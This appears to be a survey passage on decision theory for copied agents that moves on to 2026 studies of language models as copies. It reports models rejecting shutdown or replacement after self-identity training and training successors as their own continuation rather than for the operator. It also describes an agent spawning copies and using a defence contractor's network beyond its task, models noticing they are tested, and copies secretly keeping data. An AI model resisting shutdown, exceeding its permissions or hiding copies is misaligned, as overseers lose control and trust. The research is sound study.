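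The thirder and the CDT halfer both take one box at the standard prizes, but only the thirder is sure to follow the better plan if the prizes change. If the transparent box holds $400,000, taking one box is still the better policy, by $750,000 to $650,000. The thirder compares 1/3 × $1,000,000 (about $333,000) with 2/3 × $400,000 (about $267,000) and takes one box. The CDT halfer compares $250,000 with $300,000 and takes both boxes.

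The predictor could also reach 75 percent by simulating the agent every time and reversing the result a quarter of the time. A thirder's credence in being the simulation would then be 1/2, but her choice there would change the probability of a full box by only 1/2:

| How the predictor works | Credence in being simulated | Gain from taking one box, under CDT | Expected number of decisions | Product |
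|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulates half the time, otherwise guesses** | 1/3 | $332,667 | 3/2 | $499,000 |
| **Always simulates, reverses a quarter of results** | 1/2 | $249,500 | 2 | $499,000 |

The product is the advantage of the one-box policy, as judged in advance. An agent who knows only that the predictor is 75 percent accurate therefore knows what to do, but doesn't know how confident to be that she is real.

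### Agents who are only similar

Cooper and colleagues extend this method to agents who resemble each other without being copies. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with amnesia in between. Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times, and another 2 if she herself defects. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

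F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can get exactly this probability by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking, then with probability 5/6 does what most of them do and otherwise does the opposite. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under generalised thirding her credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

A simulated Dorothea makes a difference only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Her cooperation then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates from 1/6 to 5/6. Dorothea benefits only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, so the expected gain is 3 × F(p) × (4/3)p(1 − p). Cooperating is therefore worth

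(6/7 × 4F(p)p(1 − p)) − (1/7 × 2)

more than defecting under CDT. Three policies pass the test. In advance, a policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Cooperating about 88 percent of the time is best, at 2.19. Always defecting is worth 2.08. Cooperating about 36 percent of the time is the worst policy available, at 1.68, and it passes too. (The formula that Cooper and colleagues print leaves out the square, but the policies they report fit this one.)

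Three simulations work here because F is a suitable polynomial. In a second version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations produces a square root. Cooper and colleagues solve this by looking only at how Theodora's behaviour responds to small changes in Dorothea's policy. They call the resulting rule generalised generalised thirding. The credence in being at a point where agent j decides is proportional to

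ρⱼ × r(h),

where r(h) is the probability of reaching the point, as before, and ρⱼ measures how strongly agent j's behaviour responds. The rule applies whenever the dependence is differentiable, meaning that small changes in the agent's policy have effects that are approximately proportional to their size. The proof resembles Piccione and Rubinstein's, since it needs only the effects of small changes, and it gives the same result. Every ex ante optimal policy passes the CDT test.

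In this version Dorothea's best plan is always to cooperate. One valid choice of weights gives her a credence of 1/6 in being herself, and another gives 1/3. Cooperating is better with both, by 1/6 in the first case and 4/15 in the second. The credences differ because giving Theodora a larger weight goes with assuming that each choice has less effect on what Theodora does.

The method fails when a tiny change in policy can have a large effect. Suppose a predictor can read the agent's probability of taking one box, and puts $1 million in the box if and only if that probability is at least 1/2. Her best policy is to take one box with a probability of exactly 1/2, which secures the million and, on average, half of the smaller prize. This policy passes the CDT test only if taking one box and taking both have the same expected value. The right credence in being inside the prediction could make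 them equal when the smaller prize is $1,000. The best policy would be the same if that prize were $2,000, but she would need a different credence, and a belief about where she is should not depend on the size of a prize.

Cooper and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing a problem in which no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy pass. Reasonable beliefs must give some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being somewhere the agent could never be.

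The standard that all these policies meet is also open to question. Cooper and colleagues judge which plan is best as a follower of EDT would, by what each policy reveals about the other agents. If a predictor relied on the agent's genes, committing herself to one box as an adult would not cause the predictor to fill it. A strict follower of CDT would then plan to take both boxes even in advance, and could deny that she needs new beliefs to justify any other choice.

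### Predictors that simulate nobody

Radford Neal, a statistician, agrees that CDT recommends one box when the predictor simulates the agent, but not when it predicts by other means. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a predictor that sorts people into groups by their history and simple measurements, then predicts that each person will do what most of their group does. EDT recommends one box even if this predictor is right only slightly more than half the time, which Neal thinks ordinary statistics could achieve. A participant may know things about herself that the predictor does not. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70 percent of the time, but someone with a trait that only a fifth of people share should be about 56 percent confident that it was right about her, which is still enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

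Neal argues that taking both boxes is clearly rational in such a case. But nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell whether it was the real person, so CDT would recommend taking one box. If the simulations were unreliable and the predictor ran several, a participant might do best to choose at random, as Dorothea does.

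Cooper and colleagues suggest a reason to go further. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves. In that case, she might be the prediction even if nobody simulated her. This seems least plausible for Neal's statistical predictor. In a coin-based model of its 70 percent accuracy, the predictor simulates her with probability 0.4 and otherwise guesses at random, so a thirder would give 0.4 ÷ 1.4 = 2/7 to being simulated. But she knows that the predictor only looked up her group in a table, and the table doesn't behave exactly as she does. The theorem shows that a credence of 2/7 would lead her to the better plan, but it gives her no evidence for that credence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* warned against choosing a belief because it makes a decision rule perform well.

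### What a selfish simulation wants

A selfish agent has a reason to take both boxes even if the predictor simulates her. If she is the simulation, someone else will spend the million dollars. Unlike Dr Evil's duplicate, who would be tortured himself, a simulated participant has nothing of her own to gain or lose. A selfish agent should therefore decide as if she were real, in which case CDT recommends taking both boxes.

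The calculation above did assume that she wants the real person to be rich. Let k be the value she places, if she is the simulation, on a dollar that the real person receives, compared with a dollar of her own. At equal credence, taking one box is worth

(1/2 × k × 1,000,000) − (1/2 × 1,000)

more than taking both. This is positive whenever k is above 1/1,000, so the objection applies only to an agent who is almost completely indifferent to the person she may be a copy of.

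It succeeds for such an agent. Armstrong's two kinds of selfish agent both ignore the other copy when two exist, so k is zero for each. They take both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the real person leaves with $1,000. The theorems don't rule this out, because they apply only when every copy values the final outcome in the same way. Cooper and colleagues describe Dorothea as self-interested, but in six of the seven positions she might occupy, she has to care what happens to a Dorothea outside the simulation. Neal also specifies that participants care only about the money they obtain, so his argument for taking one box requires a simulated participant to count the real one's winnings as her own.

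She might do so if she thinks of the simulation as a forgotten episode in her own life. Beauty on Monday wants money to spend after the experiment, even though she will have forgotten choosing. Likewise, the real participant remembers everything the simulation does except the last few minutes, and she will live through minutes that seem the same. A person can treat the two cases alike if she thinks survival consists in this kind of psychological resemblance, however it comes about, but not if she thinks it requires the same body or memories passed directly from one stage to the next.

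A selfish person who expects the predictor to simulate her has a reason to change her preferences before the simulation runs. If she comes to want money for whoever entered the room, her simulation will want the same and will take one box. She benefits because the change causes the predictor to fill the box. A simulation that already wants money only for itself would not benefit from this change, and CDT gives it no reason to take one box.

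## AI systems that run as many instances, 2025 and 2026

AI companies run real copies of their systems every day, whereas Dr Evil's duplicate and the simulated participant in Newcomb's problem are imaginary. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can serve many users at once because its developer runs the same trained program on many machines. Researchers can ask such a system how it would choose if a copy of it were also choosing, then change one detail and ask again.

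### What there is to copy

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. A running instance combines those weights with a context, the text it has received and written so far. An operator can start a new instance with the same weights and an empty context, or copy the context as well, so that one conversation continues in two places.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, distinguish five things a model's "I" might refer to: its weights, the running instance, the model family (including earlier versions and successors), its goal, or its stable preferences. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers for the running instance, and Raymond Douglas and colleagues for the family. Only the running instance is limited to one place at a time. Deleting a set of weights would end a self that consisted of those weights, remove one member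 from a family, and leave a self that consisted of a goal intact as long as another system pursued that goal.

Parallel runs resemble the incubator because copies that an agent starts with the same instructions exist at the same time and have the same evidence. Separate conversations without shared memory are more like Beauty's awakenings because the weights persist between conversations, as the sleeper does between awakenings.

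Sleeping Beauty has the same evidence on Monday and Tuesday, whereas most instances of a model receive different prompts. An instance helping with a tax return and one translating a poem have the same weights but face different decisions. Even identical prompts can lead to different answers, because a model usually draws each word at random from probabilities that its weights determine. If a model cooperates with probability 0.7 in some situation, two instances that draw separately act alike with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They follow the same policy but may act differently, just as the absent-minded driver may if he draws again at each exit. An instance that already knew the probability of cooperating would learn nothing about the other instance from its own draw.

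### Cooperation at a stated similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how models respond when the other player is similar to them but may not be identical. They gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0 to 100 percent, for how similar the other player was. They collected ten decisions from each model at each score. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores changed this for most of them:

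| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Rises from never to always, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Rises to 70 percent at a score of 80, then falls back to 0 |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Stays at 0 |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both choices at every score and rises slowly |

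GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a follower of CDT. It treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, and defected even at a score of 100 percent. Other models read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. They then had to guess what the other player would do if it did not match them.

This guess affects how high the score must be for cooperating to be the better choice. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Let s be the score as a fraction. If an unmatched player always defects, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/2. If an unmatched player always does the opposite, defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), and cooperating is better only when s is above 3/4. Most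 models that reasoned this way made the first assumption, and a few made the second.

Kundu and colleagues turned the idea into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Suppose everyone follows a strategy s, and one player considers changing to s′. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, she assumes that nobody else would change. In a similarity equilibrium, she assumes that the other player would make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep to s. With two players, s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

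u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s),

where u(x, y) is her payoff from using x against y. If b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, it becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s′), so exact copies must play whichever strategy is best when everyone plays it.

In the example above, a player who changes from defecting to cooperating loses 1 whatever the other does and gains 2 if the other changes too, so her expected gain is 2b − 1. Universal cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, the same threshold that Kundu and colleagues report for their game. The concept also rules out the bad plan that CDT allowed Beauty when two As earned 1 and two Bs earned 2. If she always presses A, changing to B has an expected value of 2b, so she changes when b is above 1/2.

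For agents who are only nearly copies, there is a limit on how much they can lose. If R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest payoffs and there are n players, an equilibrium pays each of them at most

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

less than the best strategy that all could share. At b = 0.95, this limit is 5 percent of R for two players but about 40 percent for eleven. The models also found it hard to cooperate on the basis of similarity when there were more than two players.

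Armstrong's theory of linkings did not cover agents who will probably, but not certainly, decide alike. A similarity equilibrium gives such agents a rule, but some games have no such equilibrium when b is between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues also concede that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect at every value of b. They propose the equilibrium mainly to describe how models behave, and leave open whether an ideal agent should follow it.

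The score itself had less effect on the models' choices than this reasoning suggests. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a further experiment with five models, the prompt named the supposed source of the score, which in some cases was only a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the numbers as noise, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the noise score reached 100. Claude's return to defection at the highest scores also disappeared in this version, so it probably did not reflect a stable policy toward exact copies.

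Real similarity scores were just as unstable. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, different models' answers varied so much that scores based on agreement led nearly all of them to defect. The average payoff was 1.02, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave higher scores and earned 1.62. An agent that cooperates because another agent thinks as it does needs evidence that the similarity extends to the present choice, and most of these models did not check for it.

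### Whether they cooperate or care

Cooperation with a copy can come from a decision rule or from concern for the copy. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the players' written reasons. Maximising one's own payoff was a prominent reason at every score, while the welfare of both players was rarely a reason. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became common as the score rose. A study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which they cite, found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model. Both results suggest that the decision rule matters more than concern for the copy.

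Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, warn against inferring motives from cooperation alone. Their example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to benefit the group. The agents may have valued the group's success in itself, helped one another because they shared a goal, or found it easy to coordinate with near-duplicates. These motives lead to different behaviour when the agents' interests diverge. If a copy's reward conflicts with its own, an agent that values the group will still help the copy, but one that helps only because of a shared goal will stop.

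They therefore varied the relationship and the incentives separately in a fictional economy. Each instance earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits of upkeep per round, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below 0. The model chooses between packages that pay different amounts to itself and to another instance. They called the other instance the model's "continuation" in some prompts and a "fork" in others, but in both cases they described it as duplicating the whole context up to that point.

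GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation or a fork as highly as credits for itself. It often accepted shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two prompts described the same facts, so neither self-locating probabilities nor a decision rule can explain the difference. Perrault and Wilder attribute it to how close the other instance seemed. Parfit would have found it odd for the choice of word to matter, since both prompts described the same psychological continuity.

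Claude Fable 5.1 gave up credits, and even its own existence, for almost any other model, so its generosity towards a copy did not show special concern for copies. The models' initial choices were a poor guide to what they chose when the prompt described a repeated evaluation that measured the average number of credits a model obtained. Fable then favoured its own continuation and fork over other models, while Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly became more selfish.

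Written reasoning does not reliably settle the matter either. In several settings Sol's choices shifted, but the summaries of its reasoning contained little or nothing about the cause. Perrault and Wilder regard revealed choices and written reasons as complementary but incomplete evidence.

### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

Armstrong found that the price a selfish copy should pay depends on which copies count as "me". Hao and Ho used training to change what counts as "me" for a model. For each of five self-conceptions, they wrote 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" referred to and when that self would end. They removed any dialogue that contained a preference, an intention or a value judgement. They then trained five models on each set and gave all 25 resulting models hypothetical choices.

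In one scenario, the model learned that another deployment had the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and said whether that deployment was itself. In another, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to a substitute, which was either identical or from an unrelated model series. The average percentages were:

| Model trained to identify with | Calls the identical deployment "me" | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
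|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing in particular (the original models)** | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| **Its weights** | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| **Its family** | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| **Its goal** | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| **Its preferences** | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| **The running instance** | 0 | 11 | 5 |

The figures for "me" are not very surprising, because the definition for weights already stated that anything with the same weights was the model, wherever it ran. A model that answered "yes" was mostly applying the definition it had learned. The low figure for the family has a similar explanation. In many of the negative answers, the model said that both deployments belonged to one lineage but that neither was the whole of it.

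The choices about substitution are more informative, because the training dialogues did not say that survival was good. Models that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a proposal to delete every copy of those weights, but they usually accepted a shutdown when an identical deployment would remain. These choices fit David Lewis's weak wish, that at least one successor survives. Models that identified with the running instance rejected both substitutes, as would someone who thinks Parfit's view of survival leaves out what matters.

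These self-conceptions also affected how often models approved being copied. When a copy would bring no practical benefit, the original models approved copying their own deployment 15 percent of the time. Models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved it 42 to 53 percent of the time, and those that identified with the instance approved it 24 percent of the time. When asked to configure a more capable successor, the models that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained it as their own continuation in 43 to 48 percent of answers. The original models did so in 4 percent of answers and otherwise made it follow the operator.

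In Hao and Ho's experiments, the models could state these choices but not act on them. Each model answered a single message that fixed the options and consequences, without tools or access to its own weights. A model that rejects deletion in a story might do nothing to prevent it in practice. Each variant came from one training run, so the results do not show how much another run would differ, although similar effects across five models make pure chance less likely.

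Perrault and Wilder add that present models have no firm dispositions about such matters, and that a change of framing can greatly alter their behaviour. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. GLM mentioned this possibility in 19 percent of its ordinary answers and in 46 percent of its answers in the repeated evaluation, where the prompt had stated it outright. Since most answers omitted it even then, we can't infer from an answer that omits it that the model took the situation to be real.

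### Newcomb's problem and Beauty's coin

Researchers can also find out which rule models follow by asking them questions about decision theory. DTBench, which Epoch AI describes, contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. There are 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 that ask which choice or theory the model itself favours. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent of the first group right, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. The strongest models therefore understand what the theories imply, which makes their preferences between them easier to interpret.

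More capable models tend to prefer EDT. In their original December 2024 study of the dataset, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with greater ability, both in decision theory and in general, were more likely to take one box. Kundu and colleagues quote a similar result from Anthropic's 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.7, which found that greater capability was associated with attitudes "more favorable to EDT".

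The pattern does not show that better reasoning leads to EDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal early-2026 test of seven models, lists other possible causes: the training text may contain many arguments for taking one box, or the people who rate answers during training may find such arguments more thoughtful or cooperative.

Scores on the attitude questions are also harder to interpret than they seem. Cooper sorted the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and its updateless relatives agreed, so the model seemed to depart from all of them. On two, ordinary EDT disagreed with the updateless theories. One was unclear, and one mentioned EDT by name. Another 16 measured something besides a preference between theories. An example from the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1* asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer when it notices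 that her training method will make an AI agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could also think that no warning was needed.

All seven models in the informal test took one box. Six of them also chose to smoke in the smoking-lesion problem, where a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to give a personal answer. A follower of simple EDT would refrain, because smoking is evidence that she has the gene, while a follower of CDT would smoke. Taking one box and smoking fits both functional decision theory, a relative of UDT under which an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, and more sophisticated versions of EDT.

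The models were less consistent when the prize for taking one box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,001, or about $991, while taking both is worth (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 2,001), or about $1,010, so EDT recommends both boxes. DeepSeek made this calculation and changed its answer. Grok reached about the same figures and still took one box. A model that gives EDT's answer at the usual prizes may therefore have learned only to take one box.

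The same seven models all gave the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. But the test asked only for their opinions, and no known experiment has had a model bet on Beauty's coin. If the models bet according to both their stated beliefs and their apparent preference for EDT, they would buy Beauty's tails coupon at 75 cents and lose money on average. A model that refused at 75 cents but bought at 60 might be a thirder who follows CDT, a halfer who follows EDT, or an updateless agent with no self-locating belief.

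### Counting agents for the law

An altruist who adds up the copies' winnings must know how many copies there are, and so must a court that wants to hold one of them responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and works with systems from several other companies. Months later, investigators find that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the systems no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility. The original agent and its copies might count as one actor because they began as duplicates, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory.

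Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that the law needs. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity divides the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the system whose behaviour it is supposed to change. They think thin identity will not be enough once agents make many decisions that no human reviews.

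Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. It acts only through a secure digital certificate. Its owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can delegate limited powers to other systems. This settles the question of thin identity, because every certified action can be traced to an owner.

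Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goal. A-corps that share control carelessly will lose their assets and disappear. In the long run, each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent, however many instances or models it contains.

This proposal counts owners of property, which avoids the question of how many minds there are. It resembles Armstrong's view that identity should follow from preferences, and it has similar difficulty with selfish copies. Two instances with the same weights may both want "my task" to succeed and still compete for the same computing power. An instance that cares only about its present task also has little reason to fear a fine that its A-corp will pay after the instance has ended. The proposal depends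 on managers to keep such instances away from important decisions.

### Forgetting on purpose

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers agents who choose to forget because others will then treat them better. In decision theory, copies that cannot remember one another usually have amnesia imposed on them. Here, a player can take an imaginary pill that stops him from telling apart situations he could previously distinguish. The other players see him take it, and it does not change anyone's payoffs.

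One use is in selling information, where the economist Kenneth Arrow identified a paradox. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but after inspecting it she already has it. Suppose a report has a 50% chance of being sound, is worth $100 to her if it is and nothing if it isn't, and is priced at $60. She won't buy it unseen, because its expected value to her is only $50. If she can read it first and must forget it unless she pays, she buys it if it is sound and gains $40, and the seller risks nothing by showing it to her. Schlegel and Sun also discuss bargaining, where an agent who forgets past offers cannot build a reputation for stubbornness that would delay agreement.

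An AI agent might be able to prove that it has forgotten something, which people cannot do. It could inspect a report offered for sale inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and lets outsiders verify which code is running. The program would delete the report if the agent declined to buy it. This protection is imperfect, because researchers have extracted secrets by measuring a program's timing and memory use.

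Because AI agents are easy to copy, their promises to forget are hard to believe. An instance can delete its own context while a hidden copy keeps the report, so the protection has to cover every instance that might have read it. Schlegel and Sun let the player use the pill only once and remember having taken it. An agent that also forgot taking the pill could inspect the same report many times without knowing how often it had refused. It would then have to choose a single policy for all inspections, as the absent-minded driver does for all exits.
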